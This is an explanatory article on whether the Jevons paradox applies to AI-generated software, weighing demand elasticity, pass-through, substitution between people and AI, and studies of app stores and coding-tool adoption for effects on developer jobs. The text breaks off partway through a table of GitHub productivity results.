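# Jevons paradox and the limits of cheap software: when automating programming raises or lowers the value of software skills

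## What the Jevons paradox says and how it is applied to software

The Jevons paradox is an economic effect in which more efficient use of a resource leads people to use more of it in total. Greater efficiency lowers the effective price of whatever the resource provides, and when buyers respond strongly enough, the extra use exceeds the saving. William Stanley Jevons described the effect for coal in *The Coal Question* (1865), and later debate about it was mostly about energy. In the 2020s, programmers and executives began applying it to software, as AI made code much cheaper to produce. The Jevons argument is that people with software skills will gain even though code is cheaper, because people will find so many new uses for software. Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about AI, raised the possibility in July 2024 that if the price of writing code fell, demand for custom software might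 grow so much that companies would hire more engineers, because each engineer would be worth more to them.

### Coal

Jevons argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would increase Britain's coal consumption. People commonly expected these improvements to make up for the country's dwindling supply of cheap coal, but he called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to treat economical use of fuel as the same thing as reduced consumption. He reasoned that the coal an industry burns equals the number of works multiplied by the average tons each one burns. If ironmasters learn to smelt a ton of iron with less coal, their profits rise, which draws new capital into the trade. The price of pig iron falls, buyers want more of it, and eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the efficiency gains save. He reported that in Scotland the coal needed per ton of iron fell to less than a third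 of its old level and total consumption then rose tenfold, which implies that iron output grew more than thirtyfold.

The steam engine had a similar history. Thomas Savery's early engine wasted so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it. As Jevons put it, "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high." He reports that a later design became profitable once John Smeaton had nearly doubled its efficiency, and that further improvements brought the total gain to at least tenfold in under a hundred years. As steam power got cheaper, mines, waterworks and factories used more and more of it. Much of the case for applying the paradox to software rests on similar unmet demand, for programs that nobody commissions because they cost too much.

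Jevons himself extended the argument from fuel to workers. He wrote that new machinery puts people out of work for a time, but that demand for the cheaper product eventually increases employment. He added that seamstresses had often earned more since the sewing machine arrived, but gave no wage figures.

The Jevons paradox is not a law. Jevons excluded household coal, about a third of the total, and admitted that the result might fail "within a single branch" of industry. He fell back on the claim that progress in one trade increases activity in most others, which is looser and much harder to check. His iron figures are also a simple before-and-after comparison, and the writer he quotes on the growth of the iron trade attributes it only "in some part" to the fuel-saving hot blast. The paradox occurs only if efficiency gains lower the price customers pay and customers then buy much more. In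 farming, food became cheaper but people did not eat correspondingly more, and the share of Americans working in farming fell from 40% in 1900 to under 2% in 2024.

### Rebound and elasticity

Energy economists have a measure for how much of a saving survives. They call the lost part the rebound effect, and Stern (2020) writes it as

*R* = 1 − (actual saving ÷ potential saving).

Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, illustrate the rebound effect with an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A more efficient model should save 10. If its owner runs it more because cooling now costs less, and this uses up 1 of those 10, the rebound is 10%. This rebound is partial, so total use still falls. If the owner ran it so much that consumption rose to 102, which is 12 more than the expected 90, the rebound would be 120%. Only a rebound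 above 100% is the Jevons paradox, which economists also call backfire.

The distinction matters because partial rebound is common and backfire is not. Gillingham and colleagues concluded that existing research gives "little support" to the backfire hypothesis, though they added that economists understand the economy-wide effects poorly. UKERC, a British energy research centre, was more open to it in 2007. It found that rebound effects vary widely in size and may in some cases be large enough to raise total energy use. So even for energy, where the paradox was first described, a prediction that it will occur in a new case needs supporting evidence.

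The size of the rebound depends mainly on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1%. If a café cuts the price of coffee by 1% and sells 0.5% more cups, the elasticity is 0.5 and revenue falls. If it sells 2% more cups, the elasticity is 2 and revenue rises. Economists call demand elastic above 1 and inelastic below it. For a small improvement in efficiency, the rebound equals the elasticity of use with respect to running costs. As Gillingham and colleagues explain, an elasticity of 0.5 means that extra use takes back half the saving. At 1 it takes back the whole saving, and above 1 total consumption of the resource rises, which is the Jevons paradox.

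Translating the paradox to software assumes that the product stays the same and only its running cost changes. Gillingham and colleagues warn that real efficiency improvements often come with other changes, such as a higher purchase price or a different size, and that researchers who ignore those changes can exaggerate the rebound. AI-generated code also comes with other changes, since it arrives faster, may differ in quality from what a person would have written, and adds new expenses.

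Economists use the term "derived demand" for demand for workers or tools that exists because of demand for what they produce. A town employs bakers, for example, because its residents want bread. Demand for programmers is likewise derived from demand for software, so a boom in software helps programmers only to the extent that making the software still takes their time.

### What plays the part of coal

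The fall in the cost of code comes largely from coding agents, AI systems that take an instruction and write, run and change code over many steps. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes how these agents analyse the requirements and existing code, draw up a plan, modify files, call software tools, run tests and adapt their approach to the results. Earlier AI assistants mainly helped with single activities, such as generating a piece of code. A developer can now delegate a series of connected steps and steer the agent with goals, constraints and checks. Each run costs money, and much of it goes to work other than writing code. Schieferdecker reports that in one multi-agent system, repeated code review used 59.4% of the tokens, the units of text by which AI companies meter use.

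The closest counterpart to coal in software is the developer's hour, though no single one matches exactly. Agents let each hour yield more software, just as a better furnace let each ton of coal yield more iron. The paradox would then mean that companies buy more developer hours in total, which is a surprising claim and the one relevant to jobs.

Many people who invoke the Jevons paradox are arguing that cheaper code leads to more code. They are surely right, but this isn't a paradox, because people ordinarily buy more of a thing when its price falls.

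Others mean working software that somebody relies on, and its price may not fall with the price of code. More code means more to review, integrate and maintain. Schieferdecker cites a study of 304,362 AI-generated commits (saved changes to a code base), which found that they had introduced 484,606 issues, about a quarter of which remained in the latest version examined. Nearly nine in ten issues were "code smells", signs of poor design that may never cause a failure, and no matching count is given for human programmers. The study does show that later costs offset some of the saving on writing code. Schieferdecker therefore treats the Jevons paradox as a heuristic for software, and whether demand will grow more than proportionally as an open empirical question.

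A deeper weakness of the analogy is that an agent both makes a developer's hour more productive and does work that would otherwise have filled that hour. Jevons's engineers got more out of coal but did not replace it with another fuel. In coal's history, the agent's second effect corresponds to the arrival of oil and gas. Jevons discussed substitutes separately, in a chapter on supposed substitutes for coal, and was sceptical of them, but coal consumption did eventually fall as other fuels displaced it.

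### Four outcomes

An increase in the amount of software does not by itself mean that customers will spend more on it, that there will be more developer jobs or that each job will pay more. In popular versions of the argument, people conclude that programmers will do well simply because there will be more software.

In a hypothetical market, customers buy 100 programs a year at $100,000 each, and 50 developers build them. AI agents then lower the price to $40,000, and customers buy 300 a year. What happens to developers depends on how many programs each can now produce and how many people can do the work.

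| | Before | After, at 5 programs per developer | After, at 10 programs per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs sold | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Customers' spending | $10 million | $12 million | $12 million |
| Developers employed | 50 | 60 | 30 |
| Pay per developer | $150,000 | $120,000 | $180,000 |

At 5 programs per developer, everything rises except pay, which falls, assuming the agents have made the job easy enough for many newcomers to compete for it. At 10, customers get the same software for the same money, but 20 developers have lost their jobs, and those who remain earn more because their skills are hard to find. If customers had bought only 200 programs, output would still have doubled, but their total spending would have fallen to $8 million. A chart of new apps or lines of code is therefore evidence about output, the top row of the table, but not about spending, jobs or pay.

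### Who expects what

Aaron Levie, chief executive of the document-storage company Box, set out the optimistic reading in a December 2025 essay, *Jevons Paradox for Knowledge Work*. Levie expects demand to rise "10X or 100X" for many kinds of work because AI lowers the cost of trying things. His example is a ten-person services firm that has never had custom software because building and maintaining an app would have taken several people. Now an employee can make a prototype in a few days. In a line that Willison (2025) reposted, Levie predicts that most future AI use will go to things like "the software projects that wouldn't have been started". That prediction is about AI use, and to extend it to jobs, Levie adds the premise that agents still need people to manage them, supply context and join their output into a complete piece of work.

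The historical evidence is suggestive but thin. Levie cites computer sales, which rose from hundreds in the early mainframe years to millions in the early days of the PC, and American marketing jobs, which rose from a few hundred thousand in the 1970s to the low millions today. The marketing figures are a rough estimate that Levie got from an AI, and they don't show how much of the increase came from cheaper tools rather than fifty years of economic growth.

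Levie made a more specific forecast about programmers in a 2026 interview, Platformer's *The best argument I’ve heard for why AI won't take your job*. He predicted that there will be more software engineers in three years than now, many of them at drug companies, banks and manufacturers that could never outbid Google for talent. He reasoned that these firms can now afford to tackle problems that once took 30 or 50 engineers, because the same work now takes 5 or 10. At those ratios, keeping the same number of engineers busy would take five or six times as many projects.

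Osmani (2025) makes an even bolder version of the argument in *The Efficiency Paradox*, a reply to Levie. Each easier layer of programming, from assembly language to C to Python to ready-made frameworks, led people to write more software. Osmani thinks this pattern is so consistent that the burden of proof should shift to those who expect less work. But the evidence is mostly about output. On employment, Osmani says only that teams adopting AI tools "don't always shrink", which is limited support for shifting the burden of proof.

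Jim Rutt, who built software companies for most of his career, reaches a similar conclusion in *Jevons’ Paradox and the Fate of Software Developers*, but expresses more doubt. He thinks the paradox should apply more strongly to software than it did to coal. A new customer database creates a need for analytics, backups and compliance logs, whereas burning coal in a factory created no need for coal in the accounts office. Software is also almost free to copy but expensive to fit to a particular workflow, so cheaper development makes it practical to serve niches that generic products never did. A 50-person manufacturer might finally get a program that reads data from its machines and tracks scrap by shift.

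Rutt then questions the argument. That manufacturer may have nobody who can specify the program or cope when it breaks, in which case a lower price will not produce a sale. Rutt calls this the weakest link, though he expects the obstacle to shrink as costs fall. He also allows that total employment could rise while many current developers lose out, and that AI may move into the design work that people hope will be safe from it. Early in the essay he calls the idea that firms will need fewer programmers "almost certainly wrong", but by the end he holds the opposite view "lightly". His reasons better support the more tentative position.

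The programmer Kent Beck says economics gives two contradictory answers: machines replace labour, so there will be fewer programmers, and cheaper programs find more uses, so there will be more. Both effects can operate at once, and the outcome depends on which is larger. Optimists tend to overlook Beck's point that falling prices could delay demand, because customers have a reason to wait if programs will be cheaper next year. He suspects that cheap experiments will usually be better than waiting. He advises, "Don't bother predicting which future we'll get", and recommends building skills such as judgement and integration that would be useful in either.

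Cal Newport, who writes about technology and work, worries instead about the side effects of the predicted growth in demand. He calls this growth a "fascinating prediction" and hopes it comes true, since the alternative is a shrinking labour market. Efficient steam engines, however, brought soot and, in time, climate change. Email made messages so easy to send that the average knowledge worker now faces an interruption every two minutes. More software could likewise make working life worse, even if it is good for programmers' employment.

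Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, has applied the paradox to employment in other professions. He argued in April 2026 that as AI makes legal, consulting and financial services cheaper, their markets will expand and employ more people. He calls this the "Jevons employment effect", in which labour takes the role that coal had in Jevons's argument. In the Fortune article *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*, Angelo (2026) objects that cheaper work expands a market only if there was unmet demand. If clients already had most of the memos and financial models they wanted, firms can use AI to do the same work with fewer people. Angelo's best example is accounting, where software eliminated many bookkeeping jobs while the industry as a whole grew, and the gains went to a smaller number of better-qualified accountants.

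## When cheaper software creates more programming jobs

Angelo's objection, that cheaper work expands a market only if people wanted more of it, leaves open how much more they have to want. In *AI and Jobs* (2018), the economist James Bessen showed that when automation makes workers more productive, their industry gains jobs if the price elasticity of demand for its product is above 1, and loses them if it is below 1. In 2026 he applied the same reasoning to software developers and concluded that AI was unlikely to put large numbers of them out of work any time soon. The reasoning is sound, but for software it depends on demand still being elastic and on savings on development reaching the people who buy software, both of which are hard to establish.

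### Bessen's condition

The derivation is short. Let *L* be the number of developers and *A* their productivity, meaning the number of programs each one produces in a year. Total output is then *A* × *L*. Bessen assumes that labour is the only cost and that competition keeps the price down to cost. If a developer earns a wage *w* and writes *A* programs, each program costs *w*/*A* to make, so the price is

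*p* = *w*/*A*.

Buyers want a quantity *D*(*p*) that depends on the price. Producers make what buyers want, so *D*(*p*) = *A* × *L*, and therefore

*L* = *D*(*p*)/*A*.

Higher productivity, *A*, reduces the number of developers needed for a given amount of software, because *A* is the divisor in this equation. But it also lowers the price, which raises *D*(*p*). When productivity rises by 1% at a fixed wage, the price falls by 1%, buyers want ε% more software, and each program takes 1% less labour, so employment changes by about (ε − 1)%.

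If AI doubles developers' productivity, the price of software halves. With a constant demand elasticity of 1.5, buyers then want 2.83 times as much software. Because each developer produces twice as much as before, employment rises by about 41%. With an elasticity of 0.5, buyers want only 1.41 times as much, and employment falls by about 29%.

Under these assumptions, all spending on software goes to developers' wages. At a fixed wage, employment grows only if total spending grows, so the threshold is the same as for the Jevons paradox. If demand is elastic, faster technical progress creates jobs faster in this model.

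Bessen assumes that technology makes workers more productive without replacing them completely, and he considered complete replacement rare. He found that only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. That record ends well before coding agents appeared, and it is much less reassuring now than it was in 2018.

### Why demand stops responding

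Elasticity changes as a product gets cheaper. Bessen takes his explanation from Jules Dupuit, who pointed out in 1844 that people value the same good differently for different purposes. When stone gets cheaper, its existing users save money, and people also start using it to replace brick or pave roads. Likewise, someone will pay a lot for a first set of clothes and much less for draperies. People buy enough for every use they value above the price.

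At a high price, most possible uses are still too expensive. A price cut then adds many new uses to the few that people already pay for, and sales grow by a large percentage. At a low price, buyers have already covered nearly everything worth doing, and a further cut adds little. Economists call this demand satiation. In Bessen's notation, *F*(*p*) is the share of uses worth less than the price and *f*(*p*) is how densely uses cluster at that value. Demand is 1 − *F*(*p*), and the elasticity is

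ε = *p* *f*(*p*) / (1 − *F*(*p*)).

He proved that for several common distributions, including the normal and the uniform, this elasticity is above 1 when the price is high and below 1 when it is low.

Suppose companies have 1,000 possible uses for custom programs, and a developer costs $160,000 a year. To keep the arithmetic easy, assume the values of those uses are spread evenly between zero and $100,000.

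| Price per program | Programs per developer | Programs bought | Elasticity at this price | Developers employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 2 | 200 | 4 | 100 |
| $40,000 | 4 | 600 | 0.67 | 150 |
| $20,000 | 8 | 800 | 0.25 | 100 |
| $10,000 | 16 | 900 | 0.11 | 56 |

The first halving of the price triples sales and creates 50 jobs. The second adds only 200 sales and eliminates those 50 jobs. After the third, customers buy four and a half times as many programs as at the start, but little more than half as many developers write them. Employment peaks at 156 developers when the price is $50,000, where the elasticity of demand is exactly 1.

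The effect on programming jobs depends on the size of the price cut as well as the initial elasticity. With an initial elasticity of 4, a gradual fall in price from $80,000 would create jobs for a while. A technology that cut the price straight to $10,000 would skip that period of job growth, despite the high initial elasticity.

Bessen used this model to explain why American textile, steel and car makers added jobs for decades while machines were saving labour, and later shed them. Output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so the mills hired more people. By the middle of the twentieth century this had stopped working. The broadwoven textile industry employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and only 16,000 in 2011, although foreign competition accounts for some of that loss, especially after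 the mid-1990s. Bessen's estimated elasticities fell enormously in all three industries:

| Product | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

At an elasticity of 0.02, a 10% price cut raises sales by about 0.2%.

These estimates depend on Bessen's assumption that the values of uses follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), which he fitted to consumption per person. With this distribution, the elasticity always falls as the price falls, so the data determine only the size and timing of the decline. The fit is very close, but a curve with this shape can fit most histories of fast growth that levels off. The employment records are better evidence. Once Bessen adds population, imports, productivity and working hours, the model reproduces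 the rise and fall of jobs in all three industries reasonably well.

Bessen argues that falling prices explain the growth in consumption better than rising incomes do, although richer people buy more cloth whatever it costs. His evidence is that consumption took off after particular inventions, such as the power loom's arrival in American mills in 1814 and Ford's assembly line in 1913. Prices also changed much more than incomes. Between 1810 and 2011, American income per person rose thirtyfold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than eight hundredfold.

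It is unclear where software is on this curve, or whether it has only one. People eventually have enough clothes, but smartphones and cloud computing made new kinds of program possible, and AI is doing the same. In Bessen's model, new products change the distribution of uses, and valuable new ones delay satiation. In the later journal version, *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) suggested that today's technologies may make some industries shrink and others grow. The same could happen within software. Nearly every company already has a payroll program, so demand there is probably close to satiation, whereas few small manufacturers have had anything like the scrap-tracking program in Rutt's example.

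Bessen limited his 2018 analysis to the following 10 or 20 years, partly because a rapid fall in costs could use up the unmet demand. Demand for cotton cloth took more than a century to go from elastic to inelastic. If AI lowers the cost of software much faster than the power loom lowered the cost of cloth, demand for software could become inelastic much sooner.

### Is demand for software still elastic?

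Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, argues that demand for software has been elastic enough for decades that rising productivity has created programming jobs. He measures productivity as the price-adjusted output of American software per developer, which grew 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output grew faster, at about 9.3% a year, so companies hired more developers. Bessen finds it hard to see why another 50% gain in productivity would turn out differently.

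He gives no dates for the 9.3%. He reports that the number of developers has risen by more than 400,000, to 2.5 million, since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. If the 9.3% applied only to 2022–2025, the number of developers would have grown by about 3% a year, which is too slow to match that increase. The 9.3% is probably an average over a longer period. Fleming (2024), in *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology Software Pricing and Developer Productivity Measurement*, gives the same rate for real software spending in the US national accounts between 2007 and 2023. If the 9.3% is a longer average, it mostly describes the years before coding agents.

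A bigger problem is that output growth alone doesn't reveal the elasticity, because more than the price changed after 2003. Incomes rose, and smartphones, app stores and cloud computing arrived, so people would have bought more software even at constant prices. Suppose that these changes alone added 6% a year to demand and that prices fell by 4% a year. Then an elasticity of only about 0.8 would produce growth of 9.3%. Developer jobs would have increased throughout, as they did, but the new products would have caused the increase, while cheaper production held it back. In that case, a sudden price cut from AI would reduce the number of jobs.

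Bessen counts new and better products among the effects of automation. If AI leads to enough of them, employment could grow even though demand for existing kinds of software is inelastic. That may well happen, but past growth in output is weak evidence that it will, because it depends on products that haven't been invented yet.

The numbers also depend on the deflator, the price index that statisticians use to turn dollars spent into real output. In the official US index, software prices fell by 1.8% a year from 2007 to 2022. Fleming thinks this misses much of the improvement in how companies produce software. He estimates that prices fell by 6.4% a year from 2015 to 2021, compared with 2.0% in the official figures. Switching to his index raises the growth of real software spending between 2007 and 2021 from 9.0% to 13.4% a year, even though the number of dollars spent is the same. Naively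 dividing the growth in output by the fall in price gives an elasticity of about 5 with the official index and about 2 with Fleming's.

In-house software is also hard to measure because it has no market price. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates spending on it from production costs. As Fleming explains, the bureau multiplies the number of programmers and systems analysts by their wages, adds other costs, and assumes that they spend half their time on new or improved software. Measured spending rises when a bank hires more programmers, even if they produce nothing useful. If the same programmers write twice as much with AI, measured spending stays the same, and the gain appears in real output only if the deflator captures it. An output series that includes in-house software is therefore partly a count of developers, so it is poorly suited to explaining why their number has grown.

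A direct estimate of how demand responds to price needs a price change unrelated to shifts in demand. Enache, Friberg and Wiklander used Apple's 2021 price adjustments to compare five free-to-play mobile games on Apple's platform with the same games on Google's in six European markets. A 1% price cut raised the share of players who paid for something by 1% to 4%, but people did not play more. For paid apps, *Estimating Demand for Mobile Applications in the New Economy* calculated that developers would earn the most revenue with a 50% discount, which implies that demand was elastic at the prices they charged.

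Both results point to elastic demand, but only for single products. A game that cuts its price attracts customers from other games, which can't happen when all games get cheaper together. A seller with some control over its price will also tend to raise it as long as demand is inelastic, because each increase brings in more money. Individual products therefore tend to have elasticities of at least 1, even where demand for the whole category is inelastic. Selling another copy of a finished game also takes no programming, so demand for developers depends on how much new software people commission when writing it gets cheaper. Estimates of that for the whole market are hard to find, so the claim that demand for software is elastic is a plausible guess.

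### When the saving does not reach the buyer

Even elastic demand creates no jobs if the price does not fall. Economists call the part of a cost change that reaches the price "pass-through", and Bessen's condition assumes full pass-through. If a 1% rise in productivity lowers the price by only φ%, demand rises by φε% and employment changes by (φε − 1)%. Employment then grows only if the elasticity ε exceeds 1/φ, rather than 1. Suppose again that productivity doubles, but the price falls by a quarter instead of a half. With an elasticity of 1.5, buyers want 54% more software and employment falls by 23%. With full pass-through, employment would have risen by 41%.

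Incomplete pass-through is also why 20 developers lost their jobs in one version of the hypothetical market described earlier. Developers' productivity rose fivefold, but the price fell only from $100,000 to $40,000.

Fleming estimates that software makes up only about half of the resources that companies' technology departments use, with the rest going to costs such as computing equipment and cloud services. If agents make programming cheaper but these other costs stay the same, the cost of a working system falls by a smaller percentage than the cost of its code.

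Cheaper development may not lower the price of packaged software, because almost all of the cost comes before the first sale. Suppose a vendor spends $5 million a year developing an accounting package and sells it to 10,000 firms for $1,000 each. AI then cuts the development bill to $2.5 million. An extra copy still costs almost nothing, and customers are willing to pay as much as before, so if $1,000 was the most profitable price, it still is. Customers pay the same, and the vendor's profit rises from $5 million to $7.5 million.

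Competition could change that, since cheaper development also makes it easier for rivals to enter the market, but only if customers are willing to switch. A company that has used one accounting system for ten years has stored its records in it, trained its staff on it and connected other programs to it. If the system costs $100,000 a year, a rival charges $60,000 and switching costs $150,000, the company needs almost four years to break even. The incumbent can therefore keep its price well above the rival's without losing many customers.

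Even adding a tool can be slow in a large company, because legal, security and purchasing staff all have to examine it. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, used this delay to study GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, at 5,414 multinational firms that already managed their code on GitHub. A year after their regular contract review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs. If the date of a scheduled review matters this much for an add-on from an existing supplier, cheaper rivals will probably take years to replace a company's core systems.

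Buyers of custom software should receive more of the savings than buyers of packaged software. Fleming reports that firms that design computer systems for clients get 97% of their revenue from labour services. When a project takes fewer hours, competing bidders can quote a lower price. A company that writes its own software gets the whole saving because no seller keeps part of it. The Jevons argument is therefore most plausible for the small custom tools that Levie and Rutt have in mind and least plausible for packages with established customers.

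The price data are confusing. Software was getting cheaper long before AI could write it. *Seasonality and Prepackaged Software Price Indexes* found that the quality-adjusted price of packaged software fell by 16.8% a year from 1997 to 2003. In the US Federal Reserve note *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026) report that the official index of consumer software prices fell by an average of 5.3% a year over 25 years. They attribute this to digital distribution, outsourcing to cheaper countries and competition from free web services. Then, just as coding agents were spreading, the index rose by about 20% in the four months from November 2025 to March 2026, an annualised rate of 73%.

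Some of that jump came from flash drives, which the index covers along with software. Their prices rose by about 70% as the data-centre boom pushed up the cost of memory chips. Barbarino and colleagues estimate that storage media account for between a tenth and a quarter of the increase. The index also makes no explicit adjustment for quality. If a spreadsheet program gains an AI assistant and its price goes up, the whole increase can count as inflation.

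To see how much quality might matter, Barbarino and colleagues compared successive AI models across a range of benchmarks and found an average improvement of 39.4% over the period. If a quarter of that improvement carries over to consumer software, annualised inflation excluding storage media falls from 73% to 22%. If half carries over, it falls to about 1%. Nobody knows the right fraction, and they acknowledge that benchmark scores are a crude measure of how useful a spreadsheet is. They still think some of the price increase is real, because competition for data-centre capacity seems to be making cloud-based software more expensive to run. If a vendor raises subscription prices because customers are using its AI features more, those customers are partly paying for more AI, but the index can record the whole rise as inflation. Consumers had received no obvious price cut by March 2026.

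Some evidence from the wider economy points in the other direction. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) compared 61 private US industries. In 2022 and 2023, prices grew about 2% a year more slowly in the industries that used AI most than in the others. Part of the difference came from labour and materials costs. One would expect this if competing firms were passing savings on, but Highfill and Samuels say their results do not establish cause. Unusual inflation in the early 2020s also hit some industries much harder than others, and most companies had barely started using AI. The study covers the prices of everything these industries sell, so it doesn't show whether software itself is getting cheaper.

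### More apps, but no more use

App store data can be used to compare how much new software appears with how much people use it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked new programs in four marketplaces, and also found that AI tools increase coding much more than finished releases. New apps in Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions in the Chrome Web Store rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000, though that growth began in 2024, before coding agents were common. New apps on Google Play fell from over 120,000 a month in mid-2020 to 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. There was no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

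Demirer and colleagues then added up how much use each month's new apps attracted in their first three months on the three stores with usage data. They counted ratings for Apple and downloads for Google Play and Chrome. Total early use stayed roughly flat for Apple and Google Play and continued an earlier decline for Chrome. With more apps sharing that use, a growing proportion attracted almost nobody. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

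Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the additional apps are not very good. AI makes it easy to produce something that a store will accept, but developers still have to test it, polish it and adapt it to what users want, and easier coding may attract people who never do this. The other is that users aren't finding the good ones. They find software through search rankings, recommendations and friends, and these channels don't expand just because more apps are competing. The data cannot separate the two explanations. They have different implications for jobs, since poor quality would leave plenty of work for skilled developers, while a shortage of attention would limit how much new software is worth making.

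Flat use is weaker evidence against the Jevons argument than it first appears. Many apps were free before AI, so cheaper development could hardly raise demand by lowering their price. There is also barely a year of data since coding agents became widely available, and a new app can take longer than three months to find an audience. The growing share of apps with tiny audiences doesn't rule out the possibility that people are finding apps that suit them better, although Demirer and colleagues argue that it does. An app written for a club of twelve people could be well worth the trouble without ever collecting ten ratings.

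The study leaves out enterprise software and the programs that companies write for their own use, where cheaper development seems most likely to create new demand. For example, an internal tool that saves three clerks an hour a day would not appear in an app store. So far, the evidence from inside large companies is mostly about staffing. Raymond and Dillon found that adopting Copilot reduced technical hiring by 29%, with no change in total technical headcount after a year. That estimate includes the effect of any additional software the firms built, so new projects did not create enough work in the first year to keep hiring at its old level. But their data end in June 2025, before most large companies had coding agents.

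## How much of the work still needs people

Bessen's condition assumes that AI multiplies what each developer produces, so every extra program still takes some of a developer's time. But a coding agent can also do part of the work by itself, and the more it can do, the less work each extra program creates for developers. Whether cheaper AI creates work for people therefore depends on both the price elasticity of demand, ε, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily producers replace human work with AI when AI becomes relatively cheaper. Developers as a group gain only if ε is larger than σ.

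Studies of the tools in use up to early 2026 suggest that σ was low, mainly because people had to review what the AI wrote. Some companies are now handing much of that review to AI, so these estimates may be out of date.

### Demand against substitution

If σ is 0, people and AI work in fixed proportions, and a program takes the same amount of human time however cheap AI becomes. If σ is high, a small price advantage moves a lot of work to AI. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) gives examples of both. σ is low for an anaesthetist, who needs equipment to monitor patients, and high for a translator at a public event, whom software can replace.

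They also give an example in which a firm produces 10 reports from 10 units of software and 10 units of analysts' time, and the software then becomes twice as effective. Output rises to 13.3 reports if σ is 0.5 and to 14.8 if σ is 5. The difference is larger if the firm only wants the original 10 reports, which would take 6.7 units of analysts' time at a σ of 0.5 and only 1.8 at a σ of 5.

How many reports the firm wants depends on demand. A result in labour economics known as the Hicks–Marshall rule, after John Hicks and Alfred Marshall, combines the two effects. Suppose AI makes up a share *s* of the cost of software, wages are fixed and competition passes savings on to buyers. When the price of AI falls by 1%, the cost of a program falls by *s*%, so buyers want *s*ε% more programs. Producers also shift work from people to AI, which reduces the human work in each program by *s*σ%. Demand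 for labour therefore changes by

*s*(ε − σ)%.

When σ is 1, people's share of spending on software stays constant, so they gain only if total spending rises, as in Bessen's model. When σ is lower, labour can gain even if demand is inelastic. With ε at 0.5 and σ at 0.25, for example, buyers respond weakly to the lower price, but producers shift away from people even more weakly. When σ is 3, an ε of 1.5 creates jobs in Bessen's model but eliminates them in this one.

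Suppose AI accounts for 20% of the cost of software, ε is 1.5 and the price of AI halves. Demand for labour rises by about 19% if σ is 0.25, and falls by about 19% if σ is 3.

These figures are approximations that hold AI's share of cost at 20%. In practice, the share would change when the price of AI halves. At a σ of 3, companies move so much work to AI that its share rises to 50%, and demand for labour falls by about 30%. At a σ of 0.25, they use only slightly more AI, so its share falls to 13% and demand for labour rises by about 15%. The approximation overstates demand for labour in both cases, and by more when AI replaces people easily.

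### What the other stages cost

Writing code is only part of the cost of producing software. If coding makes up a share *c* of the cost and becomes *k* times cheaper, while everything else costs the same as before, the total falls to

(1 − *c*) + *c*/*k*

of its old level. With *c* at 0.3 and *k* at 10, the total falls to 73%. Even free code would only bring it down to 70%.

A value of 0.3 is reasonable for coding's share of the work. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at roughly 25–35% of the development cycle, with the rest going to review, working out requirements, debugging, meetings and documentation. But *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites a 2019 paper that found estimates of developers' coding time ranging from 9% to 61%. At those extremes, making code ten times cheaper would reduce the total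 cost by 8% or 55%.

The stages that AI does not automate limit the saving, but people still work on them. The table below assumes that AI does a growing share of the original work at a tenth of the cost, and that people do the rest at the old cost. It also assumes full pass-through of savings to prices and fixed wages.

| Share of work AI does | Cost per program | Programs bought, ε = 1.5 | Human work, ε = 1.5 | Human work, ε = 0.5 |
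|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 73% | 1.6 times | +12% | −18% |
| 60% | 46% | 3.2 times | +28% | −41% |
| 90% | 19% | 12 times | +21% | −77% |
| 99% | 11% | 28 times | −72% | −97% |
| 100% | 10% | 32 times | −100% | −100% |

People lose work from the start if demand is inelastic, but if it is elastic, they gain work until AI does about 94% of the original tasks, then lose nearly all of it over the last few percentage points. The gains reverse because the price of software can't fall below the cost of the AI. Once AI accounts for most of the price, automating another task barely makes software cheaper but still takes that task away from people.

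The last row is the limiting case, in which no human work is needed. Buyers want 32 times as much software, but developers get none of the work, so the elasticity of demand no longer matters to them. An elasticity of 1.5 is also a generous assumption for a tenfold fall in price, since demand would probably start to level off before the price fell that far.

If software works roughly this way, employment would grow through most of the transition to full automation and then collapse, so years of growth would be weak evidence that developers' jobs are safe.

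### Faster code and slower reviews

Several recent studies have examined whether any of the remaining stages of software production is a bottleneck, a stage that limits total output however fast the other stages become.

Demirer and colleagues found no rise in the use of new apps. They also followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, because developers in the same year might have used AI without leaving a trace. As a check, they ran the same comparison for GitHub Pro, a paid subscription without AI features, and found no lasting effect on the number of commits.

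The gains were smaller at stages of work closer to a finished product. The table shows the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, and interactive agents write and edit code while the developer watches. A pull request is a batch of changes that a developer submits for review.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% |
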